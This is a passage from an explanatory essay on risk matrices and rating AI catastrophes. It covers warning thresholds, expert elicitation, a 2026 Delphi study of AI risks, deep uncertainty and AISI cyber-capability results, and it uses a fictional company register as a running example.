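Ministers faced the same complaint when AI first appeared, in the 2023 edition. Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed in 2023 UK National Risk* (2023) reported that the Labour MP Darren Jones objected that AI was "barely mentioned". Jones, now a minister, presented the 2026 edition. It says more about AI, but its matrix still doesn't show how likely the government thinks an AI catastrophe is, or how bad it would be.

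### Colours derived from stated preferences

A logarithmic grid puts risks in a better order, but someone still has to decide where red starts. Two meteorologists at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology derive the colours from a comparison of two mistakes in *Warnings based on risk matrices*. A miss is a failure to warn of something that happens, and a false alarm is a warning of something that doesn't. Warning is worthwhile when the probability of the event times the cost of a miss exceeds the probability of no event times the cost of a false alarm. This gives a threshold:

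threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The example is a fictitious river town. At 3 metres the river floods a causeway, and residents consider a miss and a false alarm equally bad, so the threshold is 50%. At 4 metres the water closes a school, and they consider a miss three times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 25%. At 6 metres the levee breaks, and they consider a miss four times as bad, so the threshold is 20%.

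An AI company could do the same for E. Suppose that delaying a release costs $200 million and would prevent the attack. If the company counts everyone's losses, a miss costs $2 trillion and the threshold is 0.01%. E's 0.2% is 20 times the threshold, which favours delay. If the company counts only its own $5 billion value, the threshold is 3.8% and the release goes ahead. The formula doesn't settle whose losses should count, but the company must write down its answer to use it, which it doesn't have to do when it colours a cell. If the delay would only halve the chance of an attack, the threshold for the wider count would double to about 0.02%.

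The framework also has the forecaster give a probability for each severity column rather than choose one outcome, and the highest colour among the chosen cells becomes the warning. The columns are nested, so "moderate" means moderate or worse. To see why, suppose the threshold for a warning is 10%. If the columns were separate, a forecast of 9% each for moderate, severe and extreme rain would trigger no warning, while an 11% chance of moderate rain alone would trigger one. Yet the first forecast is more threatening, since it gives a 27% chance of moderate rain or worse.

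Nesting would improve the rating of C. If the company has at most one leak a year, the chance of losing at least $10 million is 15.5% and the chance of losing at least $1 billion is 0.5%. On the tenfold grid both give a sum of 9, so the rare billion-dollar leak gets as much weight as the $40 million leak the company chose for its register.

The Met Office's matrix has yellow cells in its bottom row, although the lowest likelihood class has no minimum. Read literally, the matrix would put the country under a permanent warning. In practice, forecasters issue a warning only above some small, unwritten minimum likelihood.

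Finally, the framework scores past ratings. At each threshold, the penalty for a false alarm is the threshold probability, and the penalty for a miss is one minus that probability. For a 20% threshold, the penalties are 0.2 and 0.8. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, because rating an event above a threshold has the lower expected penalty exactly when they think its probability is above that threshold. In a Sydney example with thresholds of 10%, 40% and 70%, a forecaster gave a 66% chance of more than 100 millimetres of rain, and put the chances of more than 150 and more than 200 millimetres each between 10% and 40%. The rainfall was 136 millimetres. The forecaster scored 0.3 for underrating the first event and 0.1 for overrating each of the others, for a total of 0.5, where 0 is perfect.

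Scores can also weight some errors more heavily than others. In the river town, confusing an orange warning with a red one counts ten times as much as confusing no warning with a yellow one. In a test with six fictitious forecasters, the method correctly ranked those with better information, and those who followed the rules, above the others. This shows that the scoring behaves as designed, but not whether real forecasters would improve.

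An AI company could score its ratings of wrong chatbot advice, claims and small data leaks within a year or two, and find out which of its assessors to trust. Scoring ratings of E would take much longer. With a threshold of 0.01%, an assessor who rates E above the threshold receives a penalty of 0.0001 a year, and one who rates it below receives none until an attack happens. At the register's estimate, the first attack would take 500 years on average, and until then the complacent assessor would have the better score.

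## How experts rate likelihood and consequence, and how far they disagree

E's 0.2% has to be somebody's judgement, because there are no past cases to count. Most entries in an AI risk register also rest partly on judgement, so a matrix is largely a record of opinion. Its quality depends on how the team collected the opinions and how each person interpreted the classes.

### Workshops, Delphi rounds and structured elicitation

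Experts usually rate risks in a workshop, where people from engineering, law and operations discuss each risk and agree on a cell of the matrix. This is quick, and people can correct each other's facts. But the first number mentioned tends to influence the rest, junior staff may not want to contradict their managers, and the risk register records only the cell the group agreed on.

In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer a questionnaire separately instead of meeting. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and the experts can revise their answers. Two or three rounds are common. Anonymity limits the influence of status, and the feedback lets people fix misunderstandings. The feedback can also pull people towards the middle of the group without any new evidence, so a narrower spread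 in the last round doesn't prove that the answers have improved.

In structured elicitation, experts give numbers instead of choosing classes. A facilitator defines the event and the period, then asks each expert for a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how sure they are that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. The experts discuss their differences and answer again. In the version that the mathematician Roger Cooke developed, they also answer questions whose answers the facilitator already knows, and the estimates of those who do well get more weight when the estimates are pooled.

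### What "unlikely" means

Many matrices label their likelihood classes with words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does the same in its reports and publishes a probability range for each word. For example, "likely" means at least 66% and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. In a 2014 study, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested how the public reads these words, using 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages. People took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range next to each word brought people's readings closer to the IPCC's ranges and made the words easier to tell apart.

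A risk team can easily copy that fix. It won't help much with E, though, because the IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers 0 to 1%, the same range as the register's lowest class.

Engineers have similar trouble with more technical wording. Krisper takes an example from ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard. One exposure class covers situations that arise a few times a year for most drivers, and the next covers those that arise once a month or more for an average driver. It's unclear which class a situation that arises six times a year belongs in, or whether "most" means 51% of drivers or 99%. The standard also lets engineers rate exposure by how often a situation arises or by its share of driving time, and the choice can change the class.

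### Habits of people who fill in matrices

Raters tend to avoid the ends of a scale. Krisper attributes this finding to Douglas Hubbard, a critic of risk scoring, and others, and suggests adding a class beyond the most extreme one a team expects to need, so that the real extreme is no longer at the edge. *Risk Matrices* (Pickering, 2010), a review of their use in workplace safety, describes the same tendency on the likelihood axis. Drawing on Smith, Siefert and Drain, among others, it also reports that people overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. People also exaggerate losses, especially if they have a personal interest in the outcome, and some choose the score they want first and then adjust the classes to reach it.

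The review gives no figures for how strong these habits are, so it serves as a list of things to check for. A rater who avoids extremes will lower a catastrophe's consequence score, while one who exaggerates losses will raise it.

If a rater on the example register moved every extreme class one step inwards, the result would be:

| Risk | Careful classes | Score | Classes after avoiding extremes | Score |
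|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 2 | 10 | 4 × 2 | 8 |
| B | 4 × 3 | 12 | 4 × 3 | 12 |
| C | 3 × 4 | 12 | 3 × 4 | 12 |
| D | 2 × 5 | 10 | 2 × 4 | 8 |
| E | 1 × 5 | 5 | 2 × 4 | 8 |

After E turns from green to yellow, its entry describes a 1–5% chance of losing $10 million to $100 million, an expected loss of at most $5 million a year. The true figure in the register is 800 times that. The new color looks like an improvement, but anyone who later used the entry to decide how much to spend on E would spend far too little.

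### How people read a finished matrix

The best evidence on how people read the matrices comes from two randomised experiments with members of the British public, reported in *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021). The experiments used hypothetical flood risks and the scales of the UK National Risk Register, which rise fivefold from one class to the next. Participants answered simple questions, such as which of two risks was more likely. They also answered 18 harder ones that required them to remember the fivefold steps, such as which of two risks had had its likelihood cut more.

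In the first experiment, 1,426 people each saw a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grow towards the top right, or a paragraph of text. The four groups averaged 6.5 to 6.8 out of 8 on the simple questions and 7.2 to 7.8 out of 18 on the harder ones. On the harder questions, only the group that saw the logarithmic matrix did significantly better than the text group, by about half a question.

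The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the labels. Half saw classes numbered 1 to 5, and half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, although Sutherland and colleagues told both groups that each step was fivefold. They also varied whether the key that explains the classes stood apart or was part of the axes or text. These are the average scores on the 18 harder questions:

| Format | Key | Labels 1 to 5 | Labels 1 to 625 |
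|---|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix | separate | 7.60 | 10.32 |
| Standard matrix | built in | 7.84 | 10.86 |
| Growing cells | separate | 7.40 | 10.10 |
| Growing cells | built in | 8.36 | 11.05 |
| Text | separate | 7.23 | 10.91 |
| Text | built in | 7.09 | 9.19 |

The new labels raised the average score from 7.61 to 10.39, by far the largest effect in either experiment. People with the new labels could almost read off the answers to questions about how many times more likely one risk was than another, but the advantage remained when the researchers left those questions out. Among the 369 participants who had used matrices before, the average was 9.92 with the new labels and 7.88 with the old.

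The number labels seem to matter more than the grid. Text with a separate key and the new labels scored 10.91, about the same as the matrices with those labels. On the simple and harder questions combined, both kinds of matrix beat the text, but by less than 1.5 points out of 24. The best group got only about 61% of the harder comparisons right. More participants preferred the 1 to 5 labels (42%) than the better-performing 1 to 625 labels (35%).

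On the tenfold grid, labels of this type would turn E's classes of 4 and 8 into 1,000 and 10 million, and D's classes of 5 and 4 into 10,000 and 1,000. Readers could then see at a glance that E's product is 1,000 times D's, whereas the class sums of 12 and 9 look similar. Multiplying these labels is also valid because each one is proportional to the quantity it stands for.

The participants were paid volunteers, not risk managers, and they read matrices that someone else had filled in, so the results apply best to people who see a matrix only occasionally, such as directors and officials. Specialists also misread graphs. In a survey that Sutherland and colleagues cite, 93% of responding ecologists correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary axes, but only 56% did so when both axes were logarithmic.

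### What colour does to choices

In a 2023 paper, Proto, Recchia, Dryhurst and Freeman, from the same Cambridge group, report two randomised studies of coloured cells. Participants chose between ways of reducing a risk or said how much they would pay for a reduction. The studies found preliminary evidence that people value a reduction more if it moves the risk across a colour boundary. This effect was stronger, or appeared only, among people who were good with numbers. The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix*, a leaflet on the group's research, shows an alternative design that splits the colour within a cell, so a colour boundary does not have to fall on a cell border.

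The small fix that turns D green may therefore appeal even to people with no target for reducing yellow risks, although the better email filter for C saves six times as much.

Proto and colleagues advise designers who want to inform readers without bias to consider leaving colour out. They make an exception where the colours communicate action standards, meaning the level at which an organisation must act, according to a passage from their paper quoted in *Color and Risk Evaluation*, a post on a quality-management site. The advice applies more strongly where the colours are arbitrary because no numerical cut-offs separate the categories.

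### The 2026 Delphi study of AI risks

The largest attempt to collect such ratings for AI is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which a team from MIT and the University of Queensland published in June 2026. It covers 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts about 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The 24 range from discrimination and toxic content to weapons, power centralisation and AI systems that pursue their own goals.

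The team recruited experts through direct invitations, referrals from other participants, a public form and professional networks. Experts needed two years in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions. Of the 826 people invited directly or through referrals, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The final panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them finished all three rounds. The largest group, 102 people, worked at universities, while nine worked at frontier AI companies and twelve in government. The team acknowledges that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

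The rounds ran in September, October and November 2025. Experts rated the risks they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity for the period to September 2030. They did this twice, once for business as usual, with no new AI-specific safeguards, and once for a scenario with pragmatic, cost-effective ones. In later rounds they saw histograms of the group's answers, other people's comments, and summaries, at least some of which an AI system had written. The form also showed their earlier answers, which saved time but made it easy to leave them unchanged.

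Under business as usual, the average estimated chance of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Dangerous capabilities (AI systems with abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm) had the highest average, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%. With pragmatic mitigations, both fell to about 12%. Environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%) and power centralisation (11%) also stayed above 10%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

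A 5% chance over five years is about 1% a year, five times the register's figure for E. The two figures are comparable only if "catastrophic" means something like E, which it often doesn't.

The 18 figures can't be added together either. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% or more. If the same few events lay behind all of them, it could be as low as 21.5%. The team didn't ask about this combined probability and warns readers not to infer it. Some of the risks do overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

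### Two kinds of catastrophe on one scale

The severity scale describes each level separately for ten kinds of harm. Catastrophic physical harm means more than a million deaths, and catastrophic financial loss starts at $100 billion. At $10 million a death, the register's figure, the first is worth $10 trillion, or 100 times the second. The lower levels are closer together:

| Level | Deaths, from | Value at $10 million each | Financial loss, from | Ratio |
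|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, substantial | 1 | $10 million | $1 million | 10 |
| 4, severe | 100 | $1 billion | $100 million | 10 |
| 5, catastrophic | 1 million | $10 trillion | $100 billion | 100 |

The scale uses the word "casualties" at levels 3 and 4, and the table counts them all as deaths. No single dollar value for a death makes the scale's death and dollar thresholds match at levels 3, 4 and 5. They match at levels 3 and 4 if a death is valued at $1 million, but at level 5 only if it is valued at $100,000.

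The scale can therefore put two outcomes in the wrong order. An attack that kills 900,000 people is severe, while a fraud wave that costs $100 billion and kills nobody is catastrophic, although the attack is 90 times as bad at the register's price per death. E is severe if the rater counts its 200,000 deaths and catastrophic if the rater counts its $2 trillion. The scale also has no level for a $50 billion loss, because severe losses end at $10 billion and catastrophic ones start at $100 billion. This gap appeared when the team raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion, which it did because some AI-related risks already cost more than that every year.

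Some experts read the threshold as a running total. One wrote that scams worldwide were already "well above the catastrophic $20B level", which is $100 billion divided by five years. On that reading, steady, ordinary fraud counts as a catastrophe, and making the estimate is mostly a matter of adding up losses. Someone who pictured a single $100 billion event would give a much lower figure.

Another expert asked whether to count all the harm an AI system does or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. The expert's example was a formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function and so delays their transplants. The formula may cause deaths every year, but without it the patients might not have received the more expensive blood test that could replace it.

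The research team acknowledges that the levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm, and that experts may have concentrated on whichever kind was easiest to quantify. The figures for the 18 risks above 10% are still evidence that many specialists expect very large AI harms within five years, but an assessor can't use them to work out the chance of a million deaths from any of the risks or to get a number for E.

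The team also ranked the risks by average severity. Like any arithmetic on class numbers, this can give the same score to very different expectations. An expert who is certain of substantial harm gives an average of 3, as does one who expects a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of catastrophe. The top five risks scored between 3.44 and 3.49, so their order means very little.

### How far apart the experts were

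The published intervals are easy to misread. For dangerous capabilities, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives 21.5% with a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. That describes the uncertainty in the panel's average, and it would shrink if more experts took part, even if they disagreed just as much. The spread between individuals is much wider. It can be estimated by working backwards from the interval and the number of experts in each field:

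| Risk | Experts | Average chance of catastrophe | 95% interval for the average | Estimated standard deviation between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 27 points |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 29 points |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 29 points |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 20 points |
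| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 20 points |

The last column is approximate and would be somewhat lower if some experts skipped the question. Each standard deviation is larger than the average beside it. Since nobody can answer below zero, many experts must have given figures well under the average and a smaller number must have given very high ones. For example, if three-quarters of a panel said 5% and a quarter said 70%, the average would be 21% and the standard deviation 28 points, although no expert gave an answer close to 21%.

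The written comments show the same split. On discrimination under business as usual, one expert assigned a 70% probability to substantial harm, 30% to severe harm and zero to catastrophic harm. Another thought that even with mitigations it would be hard to keep the cost under $20 billion a year, which over five years reaches the catastrophic threshold. The two may have disagreed about how much harm to expect, or only about which harms to count.

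When all 272 experts could pick their three greatest concerns from the full list, only 26.8% chose the most popular one, weapons and cyberattacks. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth by severity. Different groups of experts answered the two questions, because experts rated severity only in their own fields.

The research team also notes that experts in a field often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) do. Earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they counted only disasters on a scale of about 800 million deaths. Different definitions therefore explain part of the gap, and nobody can say how much of it would remain if both groups answered the same question.

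### Recording the disagreement

A matrix is especially good at hiding disagreement. Suppose five assessors at the fictional company estimate E's yearly likelihood separately, and all accept the $2 trillion loss:

| Assessor | Likelihood of E | Class | Colour | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1 | green | $200 million |
| 2 | 0.05% | 1 | green | $1 billion |
| 3 | 0.2% | 1 | green | $4 billion |
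| 4 | 0.5% | 1 | green | $10 billion |
| 5 | 3% | 2 | yellow | $60 billion |

Four of the five estimates fall in the same likelihood class on the grid, and the fifth is one class away. A workshop would probably record "1 × 5, green" and move on, although those four estimates differ by a factor of 50 and all five by a factor of 300. The average is about 0.75% and the median is 0.2%, so choosing between them changes the expected loss almost fourfold. The company should keep all five numbers, with the reasons for the lowest and highest.

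The assessors need to write down their estimates before they talk, or the fifth assessor may never mention the 3% estimate. Each should also give a range, as in structured elicitation. Discussion helps after that, because the fifth assessor may know about a recent test result or may be counting attacks that the model only slightly assisted.

The company should also ask whether a disagreement is about facts or values. Better tests may settle whether a safeguard would stop an attacker, but more rounds of estimates won't settle how many dollars a death is worth. Separate columns for deaths and money keep that value judgment out of the likelihood estimate, and they would have avoided much of the trouble with the Delphi scale. The wording also has to specify whether losses accumulate over the period and what they are measured against.

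Finally, the company can score the probabilities themselves, not just the ratings, on questions that resolve soon, such as whether a customer will bring a discrimination claim by the end of March. A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 80% gets 0.04 if the claim arrives and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. One surprise can badly distort a good forecaster's average over three or four questions, so the company would want dozens, which is feasible if it asks about individual customers and products every quarter. These scores would help as little with E as scored ratings do.

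## Rating catastrophes that have never happened

The fictional company puts the yearly chance of E, the mass-casualty attack, at 0.2%. With no past cases to count, it could defend almost any figure from one in a million to just under 1%, and the register's grid would rate them all the same:

| Yearly chance of E | Expected loss a year | Cell | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $2 million | 1 × 5 | 5, green |
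| 1 in 10,000 | $200 million | 1 × 5 | 5, green |
| 0.2% | $4 billion | 1 × 5 | 5, green |
| just under 1% | almost $20 billion | 1 × 5 | 5, green |

At the bottom of that range, E is a smaller risk than C or D, and at the top it is about 1,200 times as large as the other four risks combined. The tenfold grid separates the figures, with class sums from 9 (yellow) to 12 (red), but the company still has to decide which figure to enter.

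Risk analysts use the term deep uncertainty when experts can't agree on the possible outcomes, how they come about, or their probabilities. Experts disagree to some degree on all three for E.

### No past cases

A few years without such an attack rule out very little. If companies have sold capable models for three years and none has happened, the yearly chance could still be as high as 63%, because at that rate three years would pass without an attack about one time in twenty. To be 95% confident that the yearly chance is below 0.2%, a company would need about 1,500 years without an attack, and the chance would have to stay the same throughout.

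Incident databases can't supply the missing evidence for these ratings, because no database can contain a kind of incident that hasn't happened yet. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also points out that many AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so the entries may be the events that got the most publicity rather than the most likely or most severe.

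### Scenarios missing from the list

A risk matrix has no cell for a risk that nobody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) regard this as the central weakness of AI risk analysis. When a regulator assesses a new drug, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how serious it is, but not how often the drug causes it. With frontier AI, analysts can't list all the events whose frequency they want to know. Probabilities have to be divided among a set of describable outcomes, so they lose much of their meaning when the set is unknown.

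Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those somebody has imagined but that haven't happened, and those that have happened. Analysts who infer future risks only from past ones consider only the last group. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters estimate their likelihood and cost, which moves from the matrix towards a quantitative model.

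A company that keeps its matrix can at least add an entry for mass-casualty harm by any route not already listed. The rating would be a guess, but without the entry, readers of the register cannot tell whether the team considered other routes and dismissed them or never considered any.

### One cell for many outcomes

E's entry gives a single loss of $2 trillion, but attacks can vary greatly in size. Suppose there are two versions of E, each with a 0.2% yearly chance. In the first, every attack kills 200,000 people. In the second, nine in ten attacks kill 10,000 people each and the rest kill 1.91 million each. Both versions have an expected loss of $4 billion a year and fall in the same green cell. A government deciding how much vaccine to stockpile would want to know which version it faced.

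If an assessor entered only the second version's most likely outcome, 10,000 deaths, the calculated expected loss would be $200 million a year, a twentieth of the full figure.

Ziosi and colleagues doubt that every frontier AI risk has one dominant scenario. Some risks may involve several scenarios that affect one another, and there is no agreed way to express these in one score or even several. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI accepts a score, a matrix or a probability distribution as a risk estimate, but Ziosi and colleagues find little specific guidance on how to show uncertainty in any of these formats.

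### Causes that several risks share

The register rates D, the large outage, separately from E, but a single event could make both more likely. Say there is a 5% chance in any year that someone publishes a reliable way around the model's safeguards:

| Risk | Chance if safeguards hold | Chance if safeguards fail | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2% | 22% | 3% |
| E | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
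| Both in one year | 0.002% | 0.46% | 0.025% |

If D and E were independent, both would happen in 0.006% of years, about a quarter as often. The matrix uses only the last column of the table. If someone published the method, D would move from yellow to red and E from green to yellow on the same day, even though nothing at the company had changed.

Shared causes can also make very low likelihood estimates too low. One way to reach a figure such as one in 10,000 is to multiply larger probabilities as if the failures were independent. On that assumption, two filters that each miss 1% of dangerous requests would together miss one in 10,000. But if both run on the same underlying model, a request that gets past one will probably get past the other, and the true miss rate could be close to 1%.

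### When the analysis itself is wrong

Imagine that a consultant studies E and reports a yearly chance of one in a million. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a reader shouldn't simply adopt such a figure, because it is only the chance of the catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. Writing X for the catastrophe, A for a sound argument and the vertical bar for "given", the chance that the company needs is:

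P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

If there is a 1% chance that the analysis is flawed, and a 1% yearly chance of an attack if it is, this gives:

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

The result is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the consultant's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. On the tenfold grid, E would move from a sum of 9 (yellow) to 11 (red). In their own example, the probability rises from one in a billion to just over one in a million.

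One objection is that a mistake could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues agree that this holds for risks in general, but an estimate of one in a million leaves almost no room for the truth to be lower and a great deal of room for it to be higher. For the same reason, the correction hardly matters for moderate likelihoods:

| Estimate | Chance the analysis is flawed | Chance of an attack if it is | Combined chance | Expected loss a year |
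|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 1% | about 1 in 10,000 | $202 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10% | 1% | about 1 in 1,000 | $2 billion |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.01% | about 1 in 500,000 | $4 million |
| 0.2% | 1% | 1% | 0.208% | $4.2 billion |

The first three rows show the method's weak point, which is that the answer depends on two more guesses, the chance that the argument is wrong and the chance of disaster if it is. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea of the second.

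There is better evidence on how often analyses are flawed. One estimate is that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, and a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in roughly 11% of statistical results. Many of these errors wouldn't overturn a conclusion, so 1% is a reasonable but rough guess for the chance that a careful study has a serious flaw.

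The paper's main case is the safety of particle colliders. Physicists had put the chance that an American collider would create a destructive form of matter at less than two in a billion a year. Their argument took about 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake at each step would make the chance of at least one mistake about 0.3%, far above the estimate. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the reasoning. Physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom still put the risk at under one in a trillion a year. The episode is good evidence that experts miss flaws, but correcting this one did not reveal a larger risk.

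A CERN physicist said in a talk that the chance of the Large Hadron Collider causing a black-hole disaster was less than 1 in 10⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) argues that no human analysis is that reliable, so the figure can't be used as the probability of the disaster.

Ord and colleagues recommend finding a second, independent argument. If two independent analyses of E each had a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both were would be 0.01%, and the combined estimate would fall back to about two in a million. The company might argue that its model lacks the necessary knowledge and that attackers lack the laboratory skills. These arguments are only partly independent, because a better model could also teach laboratory skills. Ord and colleagues also recommend having one team estimate the risk and another try to demonstrate it, with repeated rounds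 of criticism.

Running the formula backwards avoids some of the guessing. If the company would tolerate one expected death a year from E, the yearly chance of an attack that kills 200,000 people has to be below one in 200,000. If there is a 1% chance that the company's analysis is flawed, the yearly chance of an attack given a flawed analysis would have to be below 0.05%. The company can then ask whether anyone is willing to defend that number.

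### Losses with no average

Expected loss assumes that the loss has an average. With a fat tail, meaning that the chance of a larger loss falls only slowly as the loss grows, it may not have one. The simplest example is a power law:

P(loss > x) = (m / x)^α, for any x above the minimum loss m

Say an attack costs at least $1 billion and α is 1. One attack in ten then costs more than $10 billion, and one in a hundred costs more than $100 billion. This is what each band of losses adds to the average:

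| Loss | Share of attacks | Added to the average |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 90% | $2.3 billion |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 9% | $2.3 billion |
| $100 billion to $1 trillion | 0.9% | $2.3 billion |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 0.09% | $2.3 billion |

When α is 1, losses grow tenfold from one band to the next while their probability shrinks tenfold, so every band adds the same amount to the average. The bands never end, so the average is infinite. When α is above 1, the average is finite and equals αm ÷ (α − 1), which rises steeply as α approaches 1. If m is $1 billion, the average is $3 billion when α is 1.5, $11 billion when it is 1.1 and $101 billion when it is 1.01.

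Past cases are a poor guide to such losses. If a team had records of ten attacks drawn from the first curve, there would be an even chance that the largest had cost less than $15 billion. The team might then set its top consequence class just above that modest worst case.

Real losses can't be infinite. If each death is valued at $10 million, the death of all eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. With that ceiling, the average loss on the first curve is only about $19 billion. With an α of 0.5, the average is about $200 billion if the ceiling is $10 trillion and about $18 trillion if it is $80 quadrillion. At that α, the expected loss depends largely on the assumed worst case, which the register's top class, "over $100 million", doesn't specify.

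The economist Martin Weitzman made the best-known use of this idea in a 2009 paper on climate change. Scientists have limited data on how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, so the probability of extreme warming falls slowly as the warming gets worse. Weitzman combined this with a common assumption in economics, that a given loss hurts people more the poorer they are, and that this harm grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero. The expected harm then has no upper bound, and a standard cost-benefit analysis would justify paying almost anything to avoid it. He called this the dismal theorem. He concluded that economists should be much less confident in precise cost-benefit figures, not that society should spend everything it has on the climate.

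William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in 2011 that the theorem holds only under special conditions, including a very fat tail, strong aversion to risk and a society that can't learn and act in time. The last condition is easier to meet for a sudden attack than for decades of warming. But there have been too few AI catastrophes to fit a curve, so whether E's losses have a fat tail is also a matter of judgement.

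### When the least reliable number decides everything

Most of these arguments support a higher rating for E. One objection is that when a team multiplies invented probabilities by enormous losses, the total depends almost entirely on the least reliable number. Halving E's likelihood changes the register's total by $2 billion, 120 times the expected loss of the other four risks combined.

A colleague could then add an entry for human extinction, with a loss of $80 quadrillion. Nobody can reliably tell a likelihood of one in a billion a year from one in ten million. The first would give an expected loss of $80 million, more than A to D combined, and the second would give $8 billion, more than E.

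Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger gets a man to hand over his wallet by promising him a vast reward later. However little the man believes the promise, a large enough reward outweighs his doubt. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with the engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, considers the objection that acting on tiny probabilities would mean prohibiting almost everything. It replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. E's 0.2% and many answers in the Delphi study are indeed far from tiny, but a high estimate can still be unreliable.

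Ord and colleagues reply differently. Dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. A team can use the same test for a risk register. E passes because the team can describe and investigate its mechanism, which is that attackers need expertise and a model might supply it. An entry without such a mechanism doesn't belong in the register, however large its loss.

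*Big Bang, Low Bar* also points out that risk managers often have to extract probabilities from experts' qualitative judgements, and that this is unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options. The *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either. Leaving E in a green cell also relies on a guess about its likelihood.

The objection is a sound reason not to use E's $4 billion as a budget figure. It weakens the ranking less, because E has the largest expected loss in the register unless its likelihood is below about one in 222,000 a year.

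A decision may need even less. Climate and disaster planners use a method called Robust Decision Making, which tests each option against many plausible futures instead of relying on one probability. In the example of the $200 million release delay that would prevent the attack, the expected cost of delaying is $198 million higher than that of releasing if E's true likelihood is one in a million. If the likelihood is 1%, the expected cost of releasing is $19.8 billion higher. A company that wants to minimize the most it could lose by choosing wrongly would delay if it considers likelihoods above about one in 5,000 plausible. The team therefore only has to decide whether the upper end of its range lies above that level. Ziosi and colleagues note that the usefulness of such methods for frontier AI is largely untested.

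### How quickly a likelihood goes out of date

An estimate can also be reasonable when a team makes it and wrong a few months later. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, which it expects would take a human expert about 20 hours. These are the results over four months of 2026:

| Published | Model | Result |
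|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 steps on average |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | 22 steps on average, all 32 in 3 of 10 runs |
| May | newer version of Mythos Preview | all 32 steps in 6 of 10 runs |
| July | best model tested by then | all 32 steps in 7 of 10 runs |
| July | Kimi K3 | 17 steps on average, all 32 in 1 of 10 runs |

The April results come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* and the May result from its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The July results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which AISI wrote with CAISI, its American counterpart.

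The Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to let anyone download its model Kimi K3. In July, Kimi K3 averaged about as many steps as the second-best model had in April. An assessor who rated an attack unlikely because only a few companies controlled such models would have had to revise that reasoning within months.

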